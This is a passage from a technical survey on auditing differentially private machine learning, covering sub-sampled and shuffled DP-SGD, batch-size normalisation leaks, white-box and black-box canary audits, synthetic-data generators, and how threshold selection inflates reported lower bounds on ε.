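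Nasr and colleagues tested a mechanism of this kind with a sampling rate of 1/4, a noise variance of 0.3 and 10,000 observations. They compared the attack's error rates with two theoretical curves, one from a numerical accountant and the other the Gaussian curve with the same ε at δ = 10^-5. The attack made more errors than the minimum given by either curve, especially at high false positive rates. They concluded that a tight audit of a sub-sampled mechanism may need carefully chosen thresholds and attacks with very few false positives.

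However, the gap may come from the guarantee rather than the attack. A guarantee covers both adding and removing a record, and with sub-sampling the curve changes when the two datasets swap roles. At a false positive rate of 50%, the best possible attack in this test misses 38.3% of canaries, but the curve that covers both directions only guarantees that it misses at least 34.0%. The two curves differ only at false positive rates above about 18%, so this difference would produce a gap where Nasr and colleagues saw most of theirs.

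### Putting the canary in every batch

Nasr and colleagues avoided the problem in most of their experiments by giving the canary its own sampling rate, so that it was used at every step. At each step, the trainer draws two batches of ordinary records at the normal rate and adds the canary's gradient to one of them, which gives the auditor one observation with the canary and one without.

This choice also makes the signal much easier to measure. The CIFAR-10 training run from the previous section has 2,500 steps, a sampling rate of 8.2%, σ = 2.62 and a proved ε of 8. If every step uses the canary, one step has μ = 0.38, and 2,500 observations of each kind typically give a lower bound of 0.28. If the canary joined only 8.2% of the batches, it would shift the average observation by 0.03 standard deviations, and the same number of observations would give no bound above zero.

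The drawback is that the audit no longer tests how the code samples. In the previous section's bug tests, doubling the planned sampling rate raised the true ε from 8 to 18.88. An auditor who puts the canary in every batch would get the same result with and without that mistake. Converting the result into an ε for the whole run doesn't reveal the mistake either, because the auditor has to supply the sampling rate.

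### From one step to a whole run

Without sub-sampling, the conversion is simple. If the steps satisfy Gaussian DP with parameters μ₁, μ₂ and so on, the whole run satisfies it with

μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + ... + μ_T²)

A run of 100 steps with μ = 0.1 each is therefore exactly as private as one release of the running example. If an audit shows that every step has μ of at least 0.09, the whole run has μ of at least 0.9.

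With sub-sampling, Nasr and colleagues use a numerical accountant:

1. The auditor converts the lower bound for one step into the noise level that would produce it. In the CIFAR-10 example, a bound of μ = 0.28 corresponds to σ of about 3.5.
2. The accountant computes the privacy loss distribution for one step with that noise and the stated sampling rate.
3. It combines one copy of this distribution for each step. Privacy losses from independent steps add up, so the distribution of the total is a convolution, which a computer can calculate quickly.
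4. It finds the ε at the chosen δ from the total loss L, using δ(ε) = E[max(0, 1 - e^(ε - L))].

The last formula follows from the definition of the privacy loss variable in *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026). To get a guarantee instead of a lower bound, the accountant must start from a dominating pair, which is two distributions at least as easy to tell apart as the mechanism's outputs on any two adjacent datasets.

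In the CIFAR-10 example, the converted bound is a little over 5, compared with the proved 8. Most of the remaining gap comes from having only 2,500 observations. Nasr and colleagues reported 5.80 for a CIFAR-10 network with a proved ε of 8, and 3.63 when they instead used the (ε, δ) formula on each step.

A central-limit formula can replace the accountant. When the canary is absent, the likelihood ratio for one step has variance q²(e^(1/σ²) - 1), so a run of many steps behaves roughly like a Gaussian mechanism with

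μ ≈ q √(T(e^(1/σ²) - 1))

For 100 steps with q = 1% and σ = 1.5, the formula gives ε ≈ 0.25 at δ = 10^-5, and a numerical accountant gives 0.30. With σ = 0.5, the formula gives 3.06 and the accountant gives 6.49. The formula fails at low noise because a single step can reveal a great deal, and the central limit theorem applies only when each step contributes little. Nasr and colleagues warn that such formulas can seriously underestimate the privacy loss, although in a footnote to the same paper they call the Gaussian approximation conservative in practice.

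An understated ε in the conversion of an audited step loosens the lower bound but leaves it valid. If the developer's claim understates ε, however, the guarantee is false, and an audit may appear to find a bug in code that works as the developer intended.

The conversion from step to run depends on several assumptions:

- The attacker sees the model after every step.
- The code samples records as the developer says it does.
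- All steps leak about as much as the ones the auditor measured. When Nasr and colleagues planted an image instead of a gradient, the first 250 steps gave a higher bound than all 2,500, so extrapolating from the early steps would overstate what that attacker learns.
- The noise is independent from step to step. If a bug reused one noise vector throughout and the canary's contribution never changed, 100 observations would tell the attacker no more about the canary than one would. Adding the squared μ values would still multiply the step's μ by ten.

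### A sub-sampled release with many canaries

An auditor can also test sub-sampling directly. Xiang and colleagues did this in one run with their order-statistics method. The mechanism holds a list of coin flips, one for each canary. It keeps each flip with probability q, sets it to zero otherwise, and adds Gaussian noise to every entry. The auditor guesses the flips for the 20% of canaries with the most extreme scores, then compares the number of errors with the exact trade-off curve of the mixture.

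They report that the bound was tight, while the binomial bound of Steinke and colleagues was much weaker. They had set δ to 10^-7 to keep the δ penalty small, so the penalty probably doesn't explain the gap. A more likely explanation is that sub-sampling makes guesses that a canary is in the dataset more reliable than guesses that it is out. With q = 1/2, an extremely high output is almost proof that the canary is in the dataset, but an extremely low output still leaves a one-in-three chance that it is, because the mechanism may have skipped it. The binomial bound counts both kinds of guess equally.

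This experiment covers a single release in which each canary has its own sampling decision and its own noise, so it meets the independence condition that the method needs. It doesn't show that one run can tightly audit sub-sampling over thousands of DP-SGD steps. Xiang and colleagues audited DP-SGD separately and got higher bounds than earlier one-run methods, but they describe the result at ε = 8 as strong rather than tight.

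### What shuffling does to the guarantee

In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2026), Annamalai, Balle and colleagues carried out what they describe as the first audit of DP-SGD with shuffling. They started with a simplified version, the batched Gaussian mechanism, which shuffles a list of numbers between -1 and 1, splits the list into batches, and publishes each batch's sum with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.

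The test uses two datasets in which every record is -1 except one. That record is the target, +1, in one dataset and a blank record, 0, in the other. Before noise is added, all batches have the same sum except the one containing that record, whose sum is higher by 2 with the target and by 1 with the blank record. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* conjectured, but did not prove, that this pair of datasets is the worst case for shuffling.

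The attacker doesn't know which batch holds the special record, so the likelihood ratio has to average over all the possibilities. If x_t is the output of batch t minus the usual sum, the ratio for one epoch is

Σ_t e^((2x_t - 2)/σ²) / Σ_t e^((x_t - 1/2)/σ²)

Each epoch has a fresh shuffle and fresh noise, so the attacker multiplies the ratios from all the epochs. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, comparing this product with a threshold is the best possible way to distinguish these two datasets. The formula is simple only because all the other records are identical. If they differed, the attacker would have to consider every possible order of the records.

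The next table shows results for one epoch of 100 batches with one record each, at δ = 10^-5. The last column is the ε of a single Gaussian release without sub-sampling. One epoch of shuffling can't leak more than this ε, because an attacker who also knew the shuffled order would face that same release.

| Noise σ | Proved ε with Poisson sampling | Audited lower bound with shuffling | ε without sub-sampling |
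|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.49 | 8.96 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 4.01 | 4.38 |
| 1.5 | 0.30 | 1.44 | 2.75 |

At σ = 1, shuffling the running example among 100 batches gives it almost no protection at this δ. A simple attack shows this by answering "present" if any batch is at least 5.9 above the usual sum. This happens in about 48 runs per million when the special record is the target and in 0.66 per million when it is blank, which gives ε = 4.06. Outputs this extreme nearly always come from the special batch, so the attacker doesn't need to know which batch it is.

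The fixed batch size makes this attack possible. The blank record takes the place of a -1, so the special batch stands out on both datasets. Under Poisson sampling, the other records join batches independently of the target, so they don't reveal which batch it is in. The attacker then has to detect a shift of 1 somewhere among 100 batches that otherwise contain only noise.

These audits needed up to a billion observations. The trade-off curve for shuffling is unknown, so the auditors had to use the (ε, δ) formula. At σ = 0.5, the bound had still not converged. Leakage does not always increase with the number of batches. At σ = 1.5, the bound fell from 1.44 to 0.34 when the number of batches rose from 100 to 1,000.

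Annamalai and colleagues then took 101 combinations of noise, steps and epochs from two published papers on private image classifiers and language models. In about two-thirds of them, the bound for the batched Gaussian mechanism was substantially above the Poisson ε. The largest gap was for a language model fine-tuned on the MNLI dataset, with a reported ε of 3 and an audited lower bound of 12.73. The figures were 7.53 and 13.54 for an image classifier trained on Places-365, and much closer, at 6.24 and 6.39, for one trained on CIFAR-10.

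The auditors chose thresholds using the same observations they used for the bounds, so the smallest gaps are uncertain. The large gaps are strong evidence that a guarantee calculated for Poisson sampling does not hold for the shuffled algorithm. They don't measure how much the published models leak about the people in their training data, because the audit replaced that data with a list of identical records. The paper overstates its result when it calls the Places-365 figure the actual leakage.

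### Shuffled training with weaker attackers

The same paper also audited shuffled DP-SGD on small neural networks, with attackers who see every update but control different parts of the training:

- One attacker controls only the canary's gradient.
- A second attacker also controls the last record of each batch. If a batch doesn't contain the canary or its blank replacement, the attacker sets that record's gradient to the opposite of the canary's.
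- The worst-case attacker does the same and sets all other gradients to zero, which recreates the batched Gaussian mechanism.

For networks trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) with batches of 100, the auditors set the noise so that Poisson sampling would give ε = 1, 2 or 4. The second attacker got lower bounds of 3.46, 4.66 and 5.78, and the worst-case attacker got 4.06, 5.18 and 6.43. The first attacker's bounds were all below the Poisson values, because nothing marked the canary's batch. With batches of 1,000, even the second attacker found only small gaps in some settings. An auditor who plants an ordinary canary in a shuffled training run may therefore see no violation of the Poisson guarantee, even though the guarantee is false.

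Comparing the error rates with a whole trade-off curve takes fewer observations than refuting an (ε, δ)-DP claim, but it tests whether the code runs the stated algorithm. In a test with a CIFAR-10 network and a nominal ε of 1, 1,000 observations were enough to show that the error rates fell below the Poisson trade-off curve, which proves that the code does not run DP-SGD with Poisson sampling. That result doesn't refute the claim of (1, 10^-5)-DP, which took 10,000 observations and false positive rates below 5% to refute.

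The audit also detected two faulty ways of shuffling. In partial shuffling, the program shuffles records only within a small buffer, so a record near the start of the dataset always lands in an early batch. The auditor doesn't need to know the buffer's size, because they can repeat the attack on the first batch, the first 10 batches, the first 20 and so on. In batch-then-shuffle, the program forms batches from neighboring records and shuffles only the order of the batches. A search of public code on GitHub found this order in 290 files, about 2.6% of those that both batched and shuffled, although the projects were not training private models.

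At a nominal ε of 0.1, correct shuffling gave a bound of 0.09, a buffer of 1,000 records gave 0.29, and batch-then-shuffle gave 1.00. Only the worst-case attacker could detect the batch-then-shuffle fault. In that attack, the gradients of the records in the canary's batch point in the opposite direction from those of all other records, so the whole batch stands out.

### Which guarantees are tight

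An audit can confirm that a bound is tight only if someone has proved a bound that is tight. The survey by Annamalai and colleagues listed the results for the Gaussian mechanism as of early 2025:

| Scheme | Add or remove | Replacement | Zero-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson sampling | Tight | Tight | Tight |
| Fixed size, without replacement | Tight | Some results, not tight | None listed |
| Fixed size, with replacement | None listed | Tight | None listed |
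| Shuffling | None listed | None listed | Some results, not tight |
| Balls-in-bins | None listed | None listed | Tight |

The 2025 balls-in-bins proof identified a tight dominating pair, but the resulting privacy was evaluated numerically. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) adds closed-form upper and lower bounds on the trade-off curve, and an f-DP auditor can test these bounds directly.

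*Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) describes accounting for random allocation, a more general scheme in which each record takes part in k randomly chosen steps out of t. Balls-in-bins is the case k = 1. Ordinary composition adds the privacy losses of the steps, but accounting for random allocation adds their likelihood ratios, because the attacker doesn't know which steps used the record. Privacy accountants can now compute the privacy loss distribution for this scheme. In nearly all settings with Gaussian noise, the guarantee is slightly stronger than that of Poisson sampling with the same noise and average batch size.

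Balls-in-bins uses each record once per epoch, as shuffling does, but without the extra privacy loss that the audits found. Its batches have no fixed size, so the positions of the other records don't reveal where the target went. Developers can therefore pass through all the data in every epoch with a proved guarantee, if their software can handle batches of varying size.

### Dividing by the batch size

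An implementation can sample correctly and add the right amount of noise but still differ from the algorithm that was proved private. The standard analysis covers the noisy sum of the clipped gradients, but most implementations divide this sum by a batch size before updating the model. Dividing by a fixed number doesn't weaken privacy, because the attacker could do the same. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* points out that the number is often not fixed. Some programs divide by the actual batch size, and others by the expected size, qN, where N is the number of records in the dataset. Under add-or-remove adjacency, both numbers can change when one person joins.

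The division also shrinks the noise, so an attacker can learn about N by measuring how large the noise is. One coordinate gives almost no information about this, but a model has many. Suppose the code uses all N records at once and divides by N. For a model with n parameters, the difference in noise level alone is about as revealing as a Gaussian mechanism with

μ ≈ √(2n)/N

With 1,000 records and 500,000 parameters, μ is about 1, as in the running example, even if the added person's gradient is zero. Clipping doesn't limit this leak, and the standard guarantee doesn't cover it.

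The paper derives new guarantees for both kinds of division and shows that they weaken as the number of parameters grows. The guarantee for division by the expected size is exact for a given pair of datasets when q = 1. At lower sampling rates, the derivation assumes the attacker has extra information, so a weak guarantee there does not by itself show a leak. The paper therefore also audits four published implementations, three of them built on Meta's Opacus library, and finds that all four leak more than the standard guarantee allows. These audits used small datasets, where one person changes N by a larger fraction. Earlier audits, including those by Nasr, Steinke, Xiang and their colleagues, tested the noisy sum without this division, so they could not have found the problem.

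Recent versions of Opacus divide by qN rounded down to a whole number. One extra record usually leaves this divisor unchanged, but sometimes it raises it by 1. With q = 1%, going from 9,999 to 10,000 records raises the divisor from 99 to 100. The noise level then changes by 1%, compared with 0.01% without rounding, and about 5,000 parameters are enough to give μ = 1. Developers can prevent this leak by choosing the divisor without looking at the size of the dataset.

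## Audits of trained models and synthetic-data generators

An audit of a trained model can return a bound far below the proved ε even when the proof is exact. The attacker may see too little of the training, the canary may be hard to detect, or the evaluation function may extract too little from the attack's results. Most published audits differ in all three, so their bounds are hard to compare. The causes can be separated using a few experiments that apply several evaluation functions to the same guesses, and others that change the attacker but keep the evaluation function fixed.

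### What the auditor sees and controls

In a white-box audit of DP-SGD, the attacker sees the model after every step and can work out each noisy gradient sum from two successive models. In a black-box audit, the attacker sees only the final model and can only add records to the training data.

A canary can be a gradient, a record or a whole dataset. With a gradient canary, the auditor adds a chosen vector directly to the gradient sum, usually one with the full clipping limit C in one coordinate and zero everywhere else. With a record canary, such as a mislabeled photo or a blank image, the model computes the gradient, so the auditor can't set its norm. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* tracked one such record over 30 training runs and found that its gradient norm changed during training and differed between network designs. Whenever the norm is below C,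 the canary leaks less than the proof allows. An auditor who chooses the whole dataset can also keep the other records from hiding the canary.

The proof for DP-SGD covers every dataset, every set of initial weights and every gradient of norm up to C. An auditor may choose any of these to test the proof, but the result is then weak evidence of what an outsider could learn from a normal training run. Annamalai and colleagues found that recent audits have concentrated on the weakest attacker, who inserts one record and sees the final output. Slightly stronger attackers have received much less attention, and audits that use them are no tighter.

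Nearly all of these audits require the auditor to randomly choose which canaries go into the training data. Someone who receives a finished model can't do that. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes an audit that doesn't need this random choice.

### One training run on CIFAR-10, with every step visible

Steinke and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet image classifier on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They used 5,000 gradient canaries, each in its own coordinate, and the attacker saw every training step. At a proved ε of 8, the audited model classified 76% of test images correctly, compared with 78% for a model without canaries.

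Their lower bounds on ε look loose, at 1.8 when the proved ε is 4 and 3.5 when it is 8. The table compares them with the bounds from a perfect attack on a Gaussian mechanism with the same proved ε, to show how much of the gap comes from the attack. The bounds for the perfect attack also use 5,000 canaries and the same binomial formula, with the number of guesses that gives the highest bound.

| Proved ε at δ = 10^-5 | Binomial bound from a perfect attack | Published bound on CIFAR-10 |
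|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The real attack did about as well as the formula allows. (The published figures for ε = 1 and 2 are higher, probably because Steinke and colleagues tried several numbers of guesses on the same data and reported the best result.) Better access or stronger canaries would therefore hardly have helped, and almost the whole gap comes from describing the mechanism by a single (ε, δ) pair. Consistent with this explanation, neither adding more ordinary training images nor spreading the same privacy budget over more steps changed the bounds.

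Mahloujifar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a similar network, 5,000 gradient canaries and the full training set. They trained for 2,500 steps with batches of 4,096. At ε = 8, accuracy was 77% with canaries and 80% without. Their f-DP test gave higher bounds than the binomial formula. In the later CIFAR-10 experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, switching from the binomial formula to the f-DP test raised the bound from 3.33 to 4.70 at a proved ε of 8. Neither calculation assumes that the canaries leak independently, so the increase comes from using the whole trade-off curve.

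Xiang and colleagues went further and applied their order-statistics calculation to exactly the same guesses as the binomial formula. They used a smaller network, a ResNet14, and again gave the attacker gradient canaries and a view of every step. These are averages over five runs in which the attacker guessed on half of the canaries:

| Canaries | Proved ε | Binomial formula | Order statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
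| 500 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| 500 | 4 | 0.61 | 1.89 |
| 500 | 8 | 1.04 | 3.34 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.34 | 2.19 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.69 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1.10 | 4.56 |

With 500 canaries, the new calculation roughly triples the bound. The gain comes both from replacing the (ε, δ) pair with a trade-off curve and from assuming that a guess is never more accurate than the best attack on a single canary, even when it is known which other guesses were right.

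Two of the order-statistics bounds for 1,000 canaries, 2.19 and 4.56, look wrong. The binomial and order-statistics formulas start from the same number of errors, and the attacker always guesses on half of the canaries, so a higher binomial bound should go with a higher order-statistics bound. Yet the row with a binomial bound of 0.61 has an order-statistics bound of 1.89, while the row with 0.34 has 2.19. The 2.19 is also above the proved ε of 2, which a valid lower bound should rarely exceed, let alone on average. If the trade-off curve is Gaussian, the errors behind the binomial bounds of 0.34 and 1.10 imply bounds of about 1.0 and 3.6. The rows with 500 canaries agree with the same calculation, so they are safer evidence.

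Those rows also show a loss that doesn't come from the formulas. At a proved ε of 8, a perfect attack with 500 canaries would typically give 2.1 with the binomial formula and 6.9 with order statistics. The actual attack gave 1.04 and 3.34, so it was much weaker than the one by Steinke and colleagues, although both had the same kind of access.

The choice of formula can decide whether an audit finds a bug. In an earlier paper, Xiang and colleagues audited Backpropagation Clipping, the DP-SGD variant whose noise was too small by a factor of the batch size. Their method, which assumes independent errors, refuted the claimed guarantee at every privacy level they tried, while the binomial formula refuted it only when the claimed ε was small. An attacker who could see every step needed only one run, whereas Tramèr and colleagues had trained 200,000 models to measure the same fault.

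### Only the final model, with gradient canaries

Many researchers hoped that publishing only the final model would strengthen the privacy guarantee. Proofs show that it can for convex problems, because the noise added at each later step helps protect records used early in training. This effect is called privacy amplification by iteration. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and earlier audits of final models found lower bounds on ε well below the proved value. Those audits all used record canaries, so the gap could have come from either a real gain in privacy or a weak attack.

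*Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* tested this with gradient canaries. The attacker sees only the final model but fixes a sequence of gradients before training starts. The attacker also knows the initial weights, the other records and the contents of every batch, so sub-sampling gives no protection. The paper evaluates the attack with the μ audit.

When the canary was in every step, the bound matched the proved ε, so hiding the earlier models gave no extra privacy. The running example shows why, with 100 steps on the full dataset and noise whose standard deviation is 10 times the clipping limit C. Someone who sees every step gets 100 observations with μ = 0.1 each, or μ = 1 in total. The final model depends on the sum of the 100 updates. In the canary's coordinate, the canary shifts that sum by 100C, and the noise in the sum has standard deviation √100 ×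 10C = 100C, so μ is again 1. This holds if the other records contribute the same amount to that coordinate whether or not the canary is present. The auditor has to choose the coordinate carefully in small models, but almost any coordinate works in large ones.

The result changes when the canary is absent from some steps. Suppose σ = 1 and the canary appears only in the first of 100 steps. An attacker who sees that step has μ = 1. If the later updates don't depend on the model, they only add noise, so an attacker who sees only the final model has μ = 0.1. At δ = 10^-5, this lowers ε from 4.377 to about 0.34.

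In a real network, the later gradients depend on the model and can preserve or strengthen the canary's effect. The paper therefore also tests an attacker who designs the loss function. Such a loss could, for example, push the canary's coordinate up in every later step if it is above a threshold, and down if it is below. A batch of B records can move the coordinate by up to BC per step, against noise of σC. With a large batch, the auditor can still tell from the final model which side of the threshold the coordinate was on after the first step, and a single threshold is enough for the μ audit.

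With batches that were large compared with the noise variance, the attack matched the proved bound. With small batches, a gap remained, which the paper presents as strong evidence that hiding the earlier models improves privacy, though less than in convex problems. With an ordinary loss function, gradient canaries clearly outperformed record canaries but didn't reach the bound.

### Only the final model, with a single record

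Auditing is hardest when the auditor can only add records and see the final model. Steinke and colleagues audited this setting in one training run, using mislabeled and ordinary test images as canaries and scoring each by the model's loss. The bounds were weaker with too few canaries, because chance dominated the result, and with too many, because the network couldn't memorize them all. Unlike in the white-box audit, adding ordinary training images lowered the bounds considerably.

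Mahloujifar and colleagues got higher bounds than the binomial formula in this setting too, using a model trained on 1,000 images, all of them canaries. They also tested RMIA, a stronger attack that compares the target model with reference models. The target was a network trained without any privacy protection, so the experiment shows which formula gives a higher bound from the same attack, but there is no proven ε to compare the bounds with.

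The highest black-box bounds come from audits with many runs. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, gained most of their improvement by choosing the initial weights. They first trained small convolutional networks without privacy on half of MNIST (30,000 images) or half of CIFAR-10 (25,000 images) plus the CIFAR-100 dataset. They then trained the networks privately on the other half of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The networks already fitted the ordinary records when private training began, so those records had small gradients and the canary, a blank image, was easier to detect.

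On MNIST, five epochs of this preparation reduced the average gradient norm after clipping from 1.00 to 0.51. At a proved ε of 10, the bound rose from 3.41 to 6.48.

Each audit used 100 models trained with the blank image and 100 without. The auditors converted error rates with the μ formula, and the figures are averages over five audits. The second column shows what a perfect attack would typically certify with the same number of models and a threshold fixed in advance.

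| Proved ε | Perfect attack, 200 models | MNIST, chosen weights | MNIST, random weights | CIFAR-10, chosen weights | CIFAR-10, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.89 | 0.61 | 1.43 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 6.48 | 3.41 | 4.96 | 0.69 |

The small number of models explains much of the gap between the audited bounds and the proved ε. At ε = 1 or 2, even a perfect attack would usually certify nothing. Some published figures exceed the second column because the auditors picked the threshold that gave the highest bound on the same models. These figures therefore don't show that the MNIST attack was perfect. The columns for random weights use the same formula and number of models, so their lower values reflect a weaker attack.

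Smaller training sets also made the canary easier to detect. With 1,000 records and a proved ε of 10, the bounds were 7.21 on MNIST and 6.95 on CIFAR-10. Raising the clipping limit from 1 to 10 made the audits looser and the models less accurate.

The audits came closest to the proved ε when only the network's last layer was trained privately, which amounts to logistic regression on fixed features. For a large network pre-trained on ImageNet, with the last layer trained on CIFAR-10, audits using 1,000 models gave average bounds of 0.67, 1.62, 3.64 and 9.33 (8.30 in the paper's introduction) at proved values of 1, 2, 4 and 10. These bounds are probably too high, because a perfect attack with a fixed threshold would typically certify only about 2.9 at ε = 4. At least three of the 20 individual audits also gave bounds above the proved ε, although only about one should do so at 95% confidence.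 Annamalai and De Cristofaro attribute this to variation between runs, but the search over thresholds is a more likely cause. They also report that Feng and Tramèr achieved tight audits in the same last-layer setting by tampering with the pre-trained model.

The networks in these experiments used the full dataset at every step, so an attacker who saw all the steps would face an exactly Gaussian trade-off curve. Because the final model is computed from those steps, the ε obtained through the μ formula would be a lower bound on the ε that developers prove, provided the threshold was chosen on separate models. It would not necessarily be a lower bound on what the final model alone leaks, because that model's trade-off curve is unknown. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that many researchers expect it to look like a Gaussian curve with more noise, but this is unproven.

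### Which combinations have been tight for DP-SGD

| Attacker sees | Canary and other powers | Evaluation function | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | Chosen dataset, with control of the whole training process (Nasr and colleagues, 2021) | (ε, δ) formula | Close to the bound: 3.6 of 4 |
| Every step | Gradient in every step (Nasr and colleagues, 2023) | μ formula for one step, then an accountant | Tight for one step; 5.80 of 8 for a sub-sampled CIFAR-10 run |
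| Every step | 5,000 gradients in one run (Steinke and colleagues) | Binomial formula | 3.5 of 8, because of the formula |
| Final model | Gradient in every step | μ formula | Tight |
| Final model | Gradient in some steps, chosen loss function | μ formula | Tight only for large batches |
| Final model | One record, chosen initial weights (Annamalai and De Cristofaro) | μ formula | 6.48 and 4.96 of 10; closer for the last layer alone |
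| Final model | One record, random initial weights | μ formula | 3.41 and 0.69 of 10 |

Nobody has reported a tight black-box audit of sub-sampled DP-SGD on realistic data with an ordinary loss function. Annamalai and De Cristofaro left the question open because they used full batches. An earlier proof shows that the standard analysis is tight for the final model of sub-sampled DP-SGD, but it covers all non-convex loss functions, including ones that nobody would use in practice. One-run audits could reduce the computing time needed to find an answer, since each of the 200-model audits took many hours. But they may not combine well with choosing the initial weights, which works by keeping the other gradients small, because a one-run audit adds thousands of canaries with large gradients.

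### Synthetic-data generators

A synthetic-data generator publishes artificial records that resemble the private ones. Audits of these generators have been tight only when the auditor changed how they work. The Gaussian DP audit of the table generators MST and AIM by Ganev and colleagues came close to the theoretical value (μ ≈ 0.43 against 0.45), but the auditors fixed in advance which statistics the generators would measure, so the audit didn't test the step where the generators normally choose them.

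Aketi and colleagues audited Private Evolution without changing the algorithm. The attacker is the server that runs it, which follows the protocol but plants 64 texts of its own among the 8,192 candidates that users vote on. The server sees the noisy vote totals as well as the finished text. The proved ε was 1.695 at δ = 10^-5, and the auditors converted error rates to ε with the (ε, δ) formula. Each reported figure is the best result from five planted users, with a million trials for each case.

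| Planted user and candidates | Yelp reviews | Sentiment140 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Real user, unchanged candidates | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Real user, paraphrases chosen to stand out from other users' votes | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| User whose records are random strings, with matching candidates | 1.11 | 1.09 |

Every row uses the same formula and number of trials, so the differences come from the canary. Ordinary texts are hard to detect because other users vote for the same candidates and their votes hide the planted user's, whereas almost nobody else votes for random strings. Using larger models to compare the texts made little difference.

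The remaining gap to 1.695 comes mostly from the limited number of trials, so a better canary couldn't close it. An f-DP audit could probably close part of it. The planted user takes part in only 10% of trials, so the audit would need to test the trade-off curves of a sub-sampled Gaussian mechanism, and the μ conversion would not apply. With a perfect attack and the same million trials, this audit would typically certify about 1.5.

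These bounds apply to the vote totals. The published text depends on private data only through those totals, so it can't leak more than they do and may leak much less.

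## When the reported number is a valid lower bound

Some published bounds on trained models are higher than a perfect attack would typically certify from the same number of models. The auditors usually tried many thresholds and kept the one that gave the highest bound, which invalidates the stated confidence level. Published bounds also differ in how they express uncertainty, which adjacency rule they use and whether they assume a Gaussian curve, and papers often don't state these choices.

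### Choosing the threshold on the same runs

A lower bound at 95% confidence should exceed the true parameter in at most 5% of audits. Clopper-Pearson limits guarantee this for a threshold that the auditor fixed before seeing the outputs. If the auditor tries several thresholds and reports the highest bound, the choice favors bounds that are high by chance, and the error rate can rise above 5%.

In the running example, with 1,000 runs on each dataset and the μ formula, the bound on μ averages about 0.79, 0.83 and 0.79 at thresholds of -0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.06 or 0.07. The three bounds are only partly correlated, so the highest of them averages about 0.86. Reporting the highest bound instead of the one at 0.5 raises the average ε at δ = 10^-5 from 3.5 to 3.7, although the attack is no better. Trying every observed output as a threshold raises the average further.

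Dorseuil and colleagues simulated 10,000 audits of this mechanism at each of three sample sizes. The table shows how often the bound on μ exceeded the true value of 1, which should happen in at most 5% of audits:

| Runs on each dataset | Best threshold on the same runs | Threshold fixed in advance | Threshold chosen on separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9% | 0.25% | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 9.0% | 0.26% | 0.26% |
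| 10,000 | 16.4% | 0.18% | 0.26% |

Collecting more data makes failures more frequent, though each overshoot is smaller. With more runs, the auditor can use thresholds further into the tails, which creates more chances for a lucky result. At μ = 2 and 10,000 runs, the failure rate reached 19.4%.

The other two columns are far below 5% because the calculation allows for large sampling errors in both error rates at once. At the midpoint, each limit adds 1.96 standard deviations, for a total margin of 3.92. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the two rates' sum is only 1.41 times that of a single rate. The margin is therefore 2.8 standard deviations of the sum, and sampling error exceeds it about 0.3% of the time.

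### Searching without losing the guarantee

The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of runs and calculate the bound on another. Dorseuil and colleagues compare this with three methods that make more use of the data:

- **Bonferroni correction.** The auditor lists m thresholds in advance and divides the permitted error among them. Any of the m bounds is then safe to report.
- **The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality.** The auditor adds one margin to the error rates at every possible threshold, as in the joint f-DP test.
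- **K-fold selection.** The auditor splits the runs into K parts, chooses a threshold on one part and calculates the bound on the rest. After doing this for each part, the auditor reports the highest of the K bounds, each calculated with 1/K of the permitted error.

In the running example with 1,000 runs, either splitting the runs evenly or using the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz margin lowers the typical ε from 3.5 to about 3.2, and a Bonferroni correction for 100 thresholds lowers it to about 2.9. An auditor who knows where the two output distributions lie can avoid this reduction by fixing the threshold at their midpoint.

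One-run audits have the same problem when the auditor tries several numbers of guesses and reports the best result. Splitting the canaries, the Bonferroni correction and K-fold selection still work. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality does not, because it needs independent scores and all the canaries share one run.

### How far earlier estimates move

Dorseuil and colleagues then reproduced six earlier audits, with 16 repetitions of each, and changed only how they calculated the bound. Five of the six had originally chosen the threshold or number of guesses on the same data. The table gives average results for these five:

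| Audit | Proved ε | Original method | Best valid method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, every step visible | 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| | 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
| Steinke and colleagues, one run | 1 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| | 8 | 3.57 | 3.09 |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues, one run | 1 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| | 8 | 5.18 | 4.39 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, last layer only | 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 |
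| Hidden-state audit, gradient canary in every step | 1 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| | 24 | 20.02 | 18.94 |

The reductions range from 5% to 93% and are largest where the proved ε is small. The sixth audit, by Jagielski and colleagues, had used separate models to choose its threshold. Replacing that split with K-fold selection raised its bounds by 16% to 40%.

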